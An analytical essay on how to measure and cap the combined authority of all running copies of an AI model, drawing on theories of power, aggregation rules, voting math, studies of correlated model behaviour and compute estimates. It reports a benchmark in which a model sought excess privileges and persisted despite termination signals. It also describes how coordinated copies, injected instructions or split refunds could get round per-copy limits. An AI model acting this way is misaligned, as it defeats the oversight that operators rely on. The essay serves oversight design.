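# Choosing a metric for the total authority held by an AI system

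## What it means to measure the authority of a whole model

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training. Whoever holds the file can run many copies at once, so one model can work for many firms, answering customers, writing software or moving money. A firm can restrict what each copy does, but restricting what all the copies could do together is harder, because a total limit needs a unit of measurement and nobody has settled on one. The obvious candidates are computing power, money, permissions, the number of actions and influence on later events.

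Suppose a payments company runs 20,000 copies of one model to settle customer disputes. Each copy may refund up to $200 per case and close 50 cases a day, so one copy can pay out at most $10,000 a day. A manager might accept that figure for a junior employee, but together the copies can pay out $200 million a day. If the company doubles the number of copies before the holidays, the total rises to $400 million, even though each copy's limits stay the same. A limit of L dollars on each of N copies allows a total of N × L dollars, so it doesn't cap the total unless N is also capped.

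Refunds add up in a simple way, but other powers may not. Suppose each copy can also freeze one account for a day while it works through a complaint. One frozen account is a nuisance to one customer, but freezing twenty thousand accounts at the same small bank could stop a town's wages. Rules about what a single copy may do don't cover that outcome, because it takes many copies to produce it.

### Copies, authority and irreversible outcomes

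From here on, a *model* is one set of trained weights, however many times anyone runs it, and a *copy* is one running instance of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working from). *Authority* means the outcomes that a holder can bring about with the access, resources and standing it has been given. *Total authority* is the authority that all copies of a model would have if they acted as one. At the payments company, the outcome "more than $1 million leaves in a day" is within the model's total authority but not within any single copy's authority. The total also includes copies run by other firms, even though the payments company knows nothing about them.

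The words "as if" are needed because copies that never coordinate may never do any of this. The sociologist Lukes (2021) similarly holds in *Power* that human groups usually have trouble coordinating, but that a group with no such trouble, or one that can overcome it, has power as a group whether or not it uses it. Whether the copies of a given model could coordinate is an empirical question, but a ceiling meant for the bad case assumes that they could.

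Lukes also explains why authority needs a list of outcomes to go with it. Asking whether a particular agent could bring about a particular outcome is fairly clear-cut, he argues, even if the answer may turn out wrong. The trouble starts with overall power, because somebody then has to judge which outcomes matter. His own ability to move air about by speaking is trivial, and a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than a judge who cannot, but no physical unit delivers that ranking. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, run into the same difficulty from the engineering side. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as a subtraction, then concede that neither term has an agreed scalar measure and that the formula is therefore shorthand. So the sensible starting point is an *outcome list*: a declared, finite list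 of outcomes against which to measure authority. (Whether a single number could then stand in for the list is a further question.)

Irreversible outcomes most deserve a place on the list. An *irreversible outcome* is one that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost within a stated time. Without the time limit, a felled forest would count as reversible because it will grow back in two centuries. Almost any damage that could be repaired with enough money would also count as reversible if the definition had no cost limit.

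A mistaken $200 refund is reversible, because the company can debit the customer the following week with a few minutes' work. If a copy sends a customer's medical bills to a list of strangers, the outcome is irreversible on any reasonable threshold, because no sum of money will make the strangers forget them. Many cases depend on where the thresholds are set. For example, if the copies delete the database of open disputes, engineers may be able to restore it from a backup in eight hours for $50,000. That loss is reversible for a company that can wait a day and spend $100,000, but a similar loss of drug records is irreversible for a hospital that needs them within the hour.

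Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same kind of rule to the largest cases. They say a catastrophe may fall short of an existential one if people survive and their meaningful agency remains recoverable under whatever time criteria the assessor has adopted, and that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions. That seems right for small cases too, because undoing a harm means restoring what people needed, which may be less than the exact earlier state. They add that permanent human disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster, since people could reach it through gradual delegation. A list of only sudden events would omit that possibility.

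Reversibility can also disappear when copies act together. A payments company can recover a single $200 refund. But if it holds $150 million in cash and its copies pay out $200 million in a day, it may fail before it can debit anyone. A per-copy limit chosen to keep each copy's mistakes correctable therefore doesn't ensure that the combined mistakes can be corrected.

### Permitted, able and inclined

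People often conflate what a system has been permitted to do, what it can actually cause, and what it is inclined to do. Lukes makes a similar distinction for human officials. People need to know an official's formal powers and what the official can actually do for or to them, and they may also need to know what the official might do under pressure or when behaving irrationally.

At the payments company, permission is the line in the settings that allows refunds of up to $200. Ability can be wider than permission. The refund tool may not check whether a case has already had a refund, so a copy could refund the same case repeatedly. The login that the copies share might also let them change a customer's bank details, because an engineer forgot to remove an old access right. Ability can also be narrower than permission, for example if the settings allow payments from an account that the bank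 closed last year.

Inclination can be tested directly. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks. After correcting for errors by its automated judge, it estimated that the models sought more power than the task needed in between 0 and 5.56 percent of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. When prompts told it to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

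The two results came from the same weights with different prompts. This is the main reason a metric of authority should measure what a model is able to do, and leave what it is inclined to do to other measures. An instruction can change a model's inclinations, and that instruction may come from a thief. Inclinations can also change in many copies at once, because the copies share the same weights and any flaws in them.

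A measure of a model's authority should count what the model is able to do, regardless of its inclinations. Inclinations do affect the risk, and employers rely on character when they give staff the keys to a building. A company with good evidence about a model's inclinations may therefore reasonably set a higher ceiling on its authority. But if that evidence went into the measurement itself, a well-behaved model with the password to every account would register as holding almost no authority, and the figure would jump only when somebody hijacked it.

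A measure of ability still has to specify the conditions under which the AI would act. Lukes, drawing on the philosopher Peter Morriss, distinguishes what an agent can do in its actual circumstances, which Morriss calls "ableness", from what it can do across a range of circumstances, which he calls "ability". Suppose a human reviewer at the payments company stops any batch of refunds above $1 million, but works only on weekdays. The copies cannot move such a batch on a Tuesday, but they can over a whole week because it includes a weekend. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose definition Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss in *Power and Luck*, measured power by this range, so that an actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome. The wider reading is safer for irreversible outcomes, because one day without review is enough to cause them.

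### Two errors about power

Two warnings from the philosophy of power apply closely to the candidate measures. Lukes takes both from Anthony Kenny, who in 1975 described two ways of reducing a power to something easier to observe. The first, which Lukes calls the vehicle fallacy, reduces a power to its vehicle, the thing that operates when someone uses the power. Descartes made this mistake when he tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. The second, which Lukes calls the exercise fallacy, reduces a power to the occasions of its use. Hume made this mistake when he treated the distinction between a power and its exercise as frivolous.

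Analysts commit the vehicle fallacy when they count soldiers, weapons or wealth and treat the total as power. Lukes (2012) points out that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq but found that this was not the same as having power. He finds the exercise fallacy in the work of political scientists who equated power with winning observable decisions. In his account, Robert Dahl and his colleagues looked at whether the preferences of a supposed ruling elite regularly prevailed in New Haven, and concluded that there was no such elite because different groups won on different issues. Critics replied that the powerful can also decide which questions come up for decision, and questions that never come up leave no wins to count. Power may even work without any act by its holder. Journalists under an authoritarian regime, for example, censor themselves because they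 anticipate how it would react.

These ideas need some care when applied to software, because Lukes attributes power only to agents and ties it to responsibility. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, a claim about function that requires no view on consciousness. Measuring a model's authority requires only the weaker assumption that its copies can bring about outcomes. Responsibility for those outcomes can stay with the people who deployed the copies.

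The two warnings apply to different candidates among the five. Compute and money are resources, so a measure that relies on them risks the vehicle fallacy. Idle processors with no connection to anything have very little authority. Permissions are rights. They describe what somebody has allowed, so measuring them risks mistaking formal powers for real ones. Counts of actions record the exercise of authority. A copy that holds a password for wire transfers but has never used it adds nothing to the count, though it already has as much authority as it will have when it first uses the password.

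Influence concerns effects, which are closer to what a ceiling is meant to limit, but past effects share the weakness of past actions and are hard to attribute to anyone. Barry distinguished power from luck, the chance of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful. A measure of influence therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lukes and Haglund warn against taking the distinction too far. They argue that owners of capital constrain elected politicians simply by going about normal business, and that calling this luck overlooks power that nobody had to exert. The payments company could see something similar if merchants stopped contesting small claims because they knew that the copies grant nearly every claim under $200.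 The copies would then be changing how merchants behave without taking any action that a log could record.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that measuring power by resources (the vehicle fallacy) is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally, so that the power of money depends on its distribution. The payments company example supports this. A payout of $200 million ruins a firm with $150 million in cash but would barely affect a bank with $50 billion. The dollar figure is therefore informative once the analyst also knows what the other side holds, though that takes much more data. Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, is more pessimistic. He argues that neither force nor resources nor collective acceptance picks out a stable causal capacity, one that has its characteristic effect across a wide range of social conditions. He may well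 be right about a general theory of power, but a ceiling needs only a relation that holds for a declared list of outcomes in a known setting, and that someone rechecks when the setting changes.

### Five tests for a measure

The right measure of total authority depends on its purpose. According to Lukes, Morriss separates practical reasons for talking about power from assigning moral responsibility and from evaluating whole societies. To illustrate the practical reasons, he cites Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. A ceiling on total authority is practical in this sense. The equivalent question is which copies of the model an attacker would most like to control, and what the attacker could do with all of them. Five tests for a measure follow from this purpose.

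- *Does the measure rise when the ability to cause irreversible outcomes rises?* Suppose the payments company gives every copy a tool for wire transfers, which banks can seldom recall. The number of copies, the compute they use and the daily count of actions all stay where they were until the first wire goes out. A measure that is flat at that moment has failed at its main job. The opposite fault, a rise with no new ability behind it, is less serious, since it costs the company some useful work and nothing worse.
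- *Can anyone add it up over copies?* Dollars add. Passwords do not, at least not in the same way: two copies with the same password can open only the same door. The right rule depends on the outcome and on which copies count.
- *Can someone read it before harm occurs?* The day after a bad day, a bank statement gives the payments company an exact figure. If the company can still claw the money back, the figure is useful. If it cannot, the figure helps only with the next incident.
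- *Who can read it?* The payments company has its own logs. The cloud provider knows how many machines it has rented out but may not know what they are doing. The developer can observe the copies that it runs for customers, and perhaps none of those that others run from a downloaded file. A regulator has whatever these parties report. Total authority covers all of the copies, and quite possibly nobody in this chain can observe them all.
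- *How easily can someone game it?* Under a ceiling on the number of copies, a firm can run fewer copies faster. Under a ceiling on the size of a refund, a copy under instructions to clear its queue could split a $600 refund into three payments of $200. None of this takes bad intent. Engineers who keep hitting a limit will look for a design that avoids it, and they may find one that leaves the authority exactly where it was.

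## Deciding which copies count and how to add them up

To total the authority of a model's copies, one has to decide which copies to include and how to combine their authority. Either choice can change the total by a large factor, even if the copies stay the same.

### Where to draw the boundary

Defining a model as one set of weights weakens a ceiling on each model's total authority, because a firm can meet the ceiling by training several nearly identical versions. Suppose the payments company fine-tunes its model, which means training it a little further, on old disputes. The new file is a different set of weights, so on a strict reading the company now runs a different model. If it fine-tunes one version for refunds, another for fraud and another for complaints, it has three models with some 6,700 copies each, and each model has roughly a third of the original refund limit.

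Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what an AI "self" would be. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) sets out six answers: the weights, the single instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system with everything around it. *Where is the Mind* (2026) discusses a service that routes one conversation between two models, so that even a single chat may not belong to a single model. Setting a ceiling requires a view about which copies could end up acting together, but it doesn't require settling what the self is.

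Lawyers care how copies are counted because they want to know whom to punish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should group AI systems by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy whenever either of them gets her way, the law has to punish both, since otherwise one will confess while the other carries on. Grouping by goals seems right for deterrence but is hard to use in a measurement. Arbel and colleagues concede that people have to infer an AI's goals from its behavior, and that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. They also point out that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, has developers assess the risk that a model will evade control but doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of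 instances.

It is easier to decide which copies to count by asking what could make many of them act together. They might share a flaw because they share weights, or one person might be able to instruct them all. Someone worried about a shared flaw should count every copy that uses the same family of weights, wherever it runs. If the concern is a stolen password, the count should include every copy the password gives access to, even copies of unrelated models.

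| Boundary | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One exact file of weights | Every copy of that file, at any firm | Fine-tuned versions and the next release |
| A family of weights | The file, its fine-tuned versions and perhaps neighboring releases | Other developers' models that work alongside it |
| One operator | Every copy that one firm runs, of any model | The same model at other firms |
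| One cloud firm | Copies on that firm's machines | The same file on a rival's machines, and downloads |
| One working system | Every model that takes part in a task | Copies of those models doing other tasks |

Fine-tuned versions should probably be counted with their parent model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two related Llama models from Meta, one that can read images and one that is text-only, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Fine-tuning can change behavior a great deal, so an exception might be fair where tests show that the new version has lost its parent's flaws, but the firm that wants the exception should have to run them.

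*Successive releases* are harder. If the payments company switches all its copies to a new release, the old model's total drops to zero and the new model's total starts from zero, even though the logins and limits haven't changed. There is modest evidence that releases behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that, with other features held constant, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 2.2 points more often on another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from one family, such as Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, coordinate better with each other than mixed models do. A cautious total would keep counting the old release until its logins stop working, and would count the two releases together while both are live.

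Copies served by different cloud firms all count toward the total, because they run from the same file and so have the same flaws. Adding them up requires someone to collect the number from every firm. If a ceiling allows 500,000 copies and three firms each run 400,000, each firm is below the ceiling, but the total is 1.2 million.

Nobody can count all the running copies of *downloaded open weights*, and the developer that published the file can't switch them off. Leaving these copies out makes the total too low where control is weakest, but including every copy that somebody could conceivably run makes it too high to be useful. The best available figure is a count of known copies, labeled as a minimum. It helps that a copy with no logins on a student's laptop adds almost nothing to most outcome lists, so the copies that matter most are those that somebody has connected to other systems.

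The remaining case is *agents that mix several models*. Arbel and colleagues describe a scenario set in 2030, in which someone accepts Claude's offer to speed up their home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, sends small Qwen agents to probe the router and works with the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI comes to the person's home because one of these systems used a defense contractor's network. No single model produced this outcome alone. The simplest treatment is to count an outcome toward every model whose copies played a necessary part in it. The same outcome will then appear in several models' totals, so nobody should add those totals together.

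### Four ways to add

In this example, the payments company runs three copies of the system, and the outcome list has seven entries: refund a customer, freeze an account, change a customer's bank details, delete the archive of closed disputes, send a $1 million wire transfer, refund more than $1 million in one day, and borrow money in the company's name.

All three copies can make refunds, up to the usual $10,000 a day each. Copies A and B can also freeze accounts. Copy A can change bank details, and Copy C can delete the archive. Copy B can request a wire transfer and Copy C can approve one, but neither can do both. Borrowing takes a director's signature, which no copy has.

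The *sum* adds the number of outcomes each copy can reach alone, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The *union* counts each outcome once if any single copy can reach it, which gives 4. The *largest single holding* is copy A's, at 3. *Joint ability* counts every outcome that copies can reach alone or by working together. It gives 5, because B and C can together send the wire, which no copy can send alone.

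Now suppose the company adds 1,000 copies with the same access as B. Together, the copies can now refund $10.03 million a day.

| Rule | 3 copies | 1,003 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 2,007 |
| Union | 4 | 4 |
| Largest single holding | 3 | 3 |
| Joint ability | 5 | 6 |

The sum is the right rule for the refund money, because dollars add, but it is a poor rule for this list. With three copies, the sum is seven, the length of the list, even though two of the seven outcomes are out of reach. With 1,003 copies, it has almost no relation to the list. The sum can also be too low. If the only powers left were B's to request a wire and C's to approve it, the sum would be zero, even though the two copies could still send $1 million together.

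The union is right if copies cannot combine, and the largest holding is useful if you expect a thief to take over only one copy. But neither measure changes when the company adds a thousand copies, even though the copies can then drain $1 million in a day for the first time.

Joint ability is the rule that fits total authority, since it asks what the copies could do as one. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, give it an exact form. For each outcome they look for the *smallest sufficient groups*, meaning sets of participants who can bring the outcome about and from which nobody can be removed. For a refund these are {A}, {B} and {C}. For the wire transfer, with three copies, there is only {B, C}. For the refund total, any 101 copies will do. An outcome is within reach if at least one such group exists, so the measure is

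authority = (outcomes with at least one sufficient group) ÷ (outcomes on the list),

which is 5/7 for the three copies and 6/7 for the 1,003.

Checking the copies could take a lot of work, since 20,000 copies make about 200 million pairs. Chen and colleagues avoid most of that work by grouping participants with the same assigned authority into one class. If the company gives its copies only four kinds of access, it only has to check combinations of those four kinds and count the copies that have each.

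The framework needs one change before it can measure a whole model's authority, because it counts every participant separately, including copies of the same model. In the coding tool Codex, for example, an outcome requires an average of 1.467 participants whether the reviewer is a person or a language model. But total authority depends on who the reviewer is. If a person has to approve the wire, the copies can't send it on their own. If copy C approves it, the requester and approver have the same weights, so the wire counts toward the model's total. In either case, permissions determine whether an extra participant duplicates a power or becomes a necessary check on it.

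### What a coordinated bloc can do

Some outcomes happen when a total reaches a threshold, as when a marketplace removes a seller after enough bad ratings. Voting theory is useful in such cases because it shows exactly how much coordination adds to a group's influence.

Suppose n people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and b copies all vote yes. Score a yes as +1 and a no as −1. The people's votes then add up to a number centered on zero, with a standard deviation of √n. For large n that number follows a bell curve, as *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) sets out. The copies win as long as the people's total stays above −b, so

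chance that the bloc wins ≈ Φ(b / √n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable comes out less than z standard deviations above its average.

With a million other voters, √n is 1,000, so a bloc of 1,000 copies wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent, and a bloc of 2,000 wins about 98 percent of the time. These blocs equal only 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the other voters, but they usually win because a million coin tosses nearly cancel out, leaving an average margin of only about 800 votes. A single copy gets its way 50.04 percent of the time. If the thousand copies each toss their own coin, yes wins half the time, so the rise from 50 to 84 percent comes entirely from voting together.

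The square root comes from L. S. Penrose's 1946 work on majority voting. In his model, one voter's chance of deciding the result falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters, n, grows. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives this result and gives the chance as 1/n if voters are perfectly correlated.

The bloc calculation assumes that the other voters are independent, that each is equally likely to go either way, that all votes weigh the same, and that nobody reacts to the bloc. Real electorates violate these assumptions. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing model, which makes the first two assumptions, on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. The chance of a decisive vote fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of voters, because large electorates produce fewer close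 elections than coin tosses would. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out more generally that indexes of voting power depend on a statistical model of how people vote, even though they look like definitions.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi mention a slightly more realistic model, in which everybody votes yes with the same probability, but that probability varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They consider even this model too simple, but it raises the standard deviation of the people's total from 1,000 votes to about 100,000. A bloc of 1,000 copies then wins 50.4 percent of the time, and it would take about 100,000 copies to get back to 84 percent.

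So the 84 percent is not a forecast, but a bloc's power still depends on its size relative to the spread in everybody else's total, and people can measure that spread. A marketplace could look at how much a seller's ratings usually move in a week and work out how many coordinated ratings would outweigh that movement. Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that forming a bloc can raise its members' power partly at other voters' expense and lower the average for the whole electorate, which is one reason individual influences don't add up to a fixed total. In his simple model, members have the most power when their bloc has about 1.4√n voters, or 1,400 in an electorate of a million.

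### How alike copies are in practice

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether copies would form a bloc if nobody organized them. The researchers asked 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of three instructions, for 28,800 answers in all, with no memory shared between them. One instruction was only to give a valid answer. The other two offered a reward, either for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States. The figures below are the chance that two participants gave the same answer.

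| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Copies gave matching answers much more often than people did, even when nothing rewarded matching, and they had difficulty giving different answers when rewarded for it. Under that reward, Google's Gemma 3 27B still matched 93 percent of the time, though DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11 percent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, which suggests that the matching comes mostly from similar habits and relatively little from reasoning about the partner.

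Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash*, used strategic games instead. They told each copy that the other players ran the same model, allowed no communication, and played about 53,000 games with 13 models. A score of 0 means a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own move, and a score of 1 means the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to 1.00 in four. The 11 smaller open-weight models scored lower. Several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, in games that rewarded the players for choosing different actions.

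Larger groups did worse. When four to six copies played in two teams, with two actions to choose from, eight of the open-weight models fell below the equilibrium in the coordination game. With three actions, nearly all of them did in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so the result may not hold for the systems that people would most want to limit. However, every open-weight model beat the equilibrium with two actions in a game that gave a reward only if each team reached a target number, which is the game closest to draining an account through many small refunds.

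Together, these experiments suggest that copies are good at doing the same thing and bad at splitting up roles. That weakness offers limited protection. Draining $1 million through refunds only requires copies to all do the same thing. Sending the wire requires one copy to request it and another to approve it, but the company has already assigned those roles through its logins, so the copies don't have to work them out.

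Different models also tend to fail together, which makes them less useful as checks on each other. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time across 349 models on one leaderboard, against 12.7 percent by chance, and 60 percent of the time across 71 models on another, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82; the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on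 98.4 percent of the questions.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a single tempting wrong answer will fool unrelated test-takers in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question and using that rate as the baseline for the pair being tested.

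A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor involving time, produced only two main clusters of answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image, a river, in 80.5 percent of the answers, and many rarer images. They also showed that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the original paper's similarity threshold, and that the original paper had no human baseline. But the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the criticism does not account for all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

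### When to treat copies as one holder

That last finding supports the view that it's a mistake to count copies as a single holder. Nearly all of these experiments gave every copy the same words, whereas copies at work read different cases, follow different instructions and use different tools. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement fell when they gave the models different personas, and the power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues measured also depended heavily on the prompt. Two copies may even work against each other, if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller. Given this evidence and the poor results in team games, it seems unlikely that all the copies of a model would spontaneously act as one. Treating them as if they would is a worst-case assumption, and it means a small firm could reach a limit because of what strangers do with the same model.

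I think typical behavior is a poor guide to irreversible outcomes, though the objection is right about typical behavior. Suppose that each of the payments company's 20,000 copies has a 1 percent chance per day of wrongly paying out its full $10,000. If the errors are independent, about 200 copies fail each day, give or take 14, and the company loses about $2 million. If the copies all fail together, the company has a 99 percent chance of losing nothing on a given day and a 1 percent chance of losing $200 million. The average loss is the same, but a joint failure would exceed the company's $150 million in cash, which could cover many days of independent errors.

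The worst-case assumption, that all the copies act together, is reasonable when nobody could repair the result and something could plausibly make them do so. One manager or one thief might instruct them all. The copies might message each other, or write to files that other copies read. Every copy might read the same text, such as a complaint template containing hidden instructions, or the developer might push an update that changes them all overnight.

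Any of these could happen to the payments company's own 20,000 copies, so the company should treat them as one holder for everything on its list. Copies at other firms have different logins and managers, but they share the same weights, and the developer can update all of them except the downloaded ones. It makes sense for the developer to treat those copies as one holder for irreversible outcomes. Separate totals are fair for reversible outcomes at firms with separate logins and no channel between them, because a mistaken $200 refund at one firm is no harder to recover when another firm makes the same mistake.

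## Measuring by compute

Every running copy needs chips, including copies that nobody has registered, so compute, the amount of calculation that computers do, is an obvious substitute for a count of copies. However, people use "compute" for several quantities, and these can differ severalfold at a single company.

### Which compute to count

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some laws use it to decide which models to regulate, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a model is trained once, so its training compute is the same whether the payments company runs 20,000 copies or 40,000.

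*Inference compute* is what it takes to run the finished model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token costs a certain number of operations. If C is the number of operations available per day, and each copy needs c operations per day to do its job, then

number of working copies ≤ C / c.

Inference compute affects an AI system's total authority most directly. Training compute matters indirectly, because it can make each copy of the system more capable, and a more capable copy can do more with the same access.

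*Chips* supply the capacity for both, and counting the chips a company owns can give a very different result from counting the chips it uses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates the two figures for Google in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It measures chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. By its median estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. About 69 percent of that capacity was operational, and Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used 46 percent of the operational part, or 1.58 million H100 equivalents. That is less than a third of what Google owned. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use, so a limit on ownership would barely affect them.

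Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five developers' compute use at the end of 2025, with research, training and inference counted together.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
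| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has relatively good support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix to convert this into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how the parent companies split their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing which ads to show.

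A measure of total authority should include the machines that a company's partners use to run its models. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the Microsoft machines that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, whereas the Anthropic figure includes the equivalent machines. Epoch thinks such choices could change the estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

Subtracting the compute that developers use for research, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, could leave out some of the copies with the most authority. Developers run copies for research too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. A copy working inside a lab may also have access to systems that no customer's copy can reach.

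Counting the world's chips instead would include every copy of the system, but also much else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, openly published models, video generation, recommendation systems and other uses. A chip count alone doesn't show which model the chips are running.

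### From computation to labor

Operations per day mean little to most people, so it helps to convert them into something like a number of workers. Epoch AI attempted this for OpenAI in October 2025, with the formula

digital workers = tokens the models process per day ÷ tokens a human worker effectively processes per day.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first used press reports to put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 480,000 H100 equivalents, enough for some 10²⁵ operations a day after allowing for chips running well below their rated speed. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day, which makes 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for business customers who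 connect to the model directly gives 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute. Over an eight-hour day, this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

That figure is based on a GPT-5 token being equivalent to a token of human thought, which may be wrong. Epoch therefore tried another conversion, based on software tasks from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

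The estimates in the tens of millions and the lower ones use the same volume of text and differ only in how much text they count as a day's work. Epoch combined both rates for converting text into days of work into one distribution, with a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. An older method divides the operations by the speed of the human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gives about 100,000 workers. That is one-seventieth of the median, although Epoch describes the gap as 500-fold in its post.

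The conversion covers only tasks that the model can already do. Seven million digital workers could not take over seven million people's jobs, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do. One copy of the model may also do the work of many digital workers. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At 10 times human speed, a copy that runs around the clock does 30 human workdays of work in a day, so 7 million digital workers would be only about 230,000 copies.

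The payments company example shows how much the exchange rate matters. If each dispute takes 20,000 tokens, the company's 20,000 copies use 20 billion tokens a day to handle a million disputes. That is equivalent to 83,000 workers at the thinking-speed rate, or 2,500 to 25,000 at the METR rate. A manager could use these numbers to compare the copies with a call center, but would have to check the refund limits to learn that the copies can pay out $200 million a day.

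### Many copies or longer thinking

Newer models can use more compute on a problem by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, which is called inference scaling. The same chips can run either many copies with short chains of reasoning or a few with longer ones. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies. One could equally say that each copy becomes 100 times slower.

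Without changing its total compute, the payments company could replace its 20,000 copies with 200 that each think 100 times longer. The total refund limit would fall from $200 million a day to $2 million, because each copy can still refund only $10,000. But the 200 copies might be better at finding the flaw in the refund tool that lets them refund the same case repeatedly. Ord says that longer thinking helps most with tasks that have checkable solutions and tasks that take people a long time. Searching software for weaknesses fits both descriptions. A limit on operations at least covers both arrangements, whereas under a limit on the number of copies, the switch to 200 would count as a large reduction in authority.

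How much longer thinking helps is an empirical question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference.

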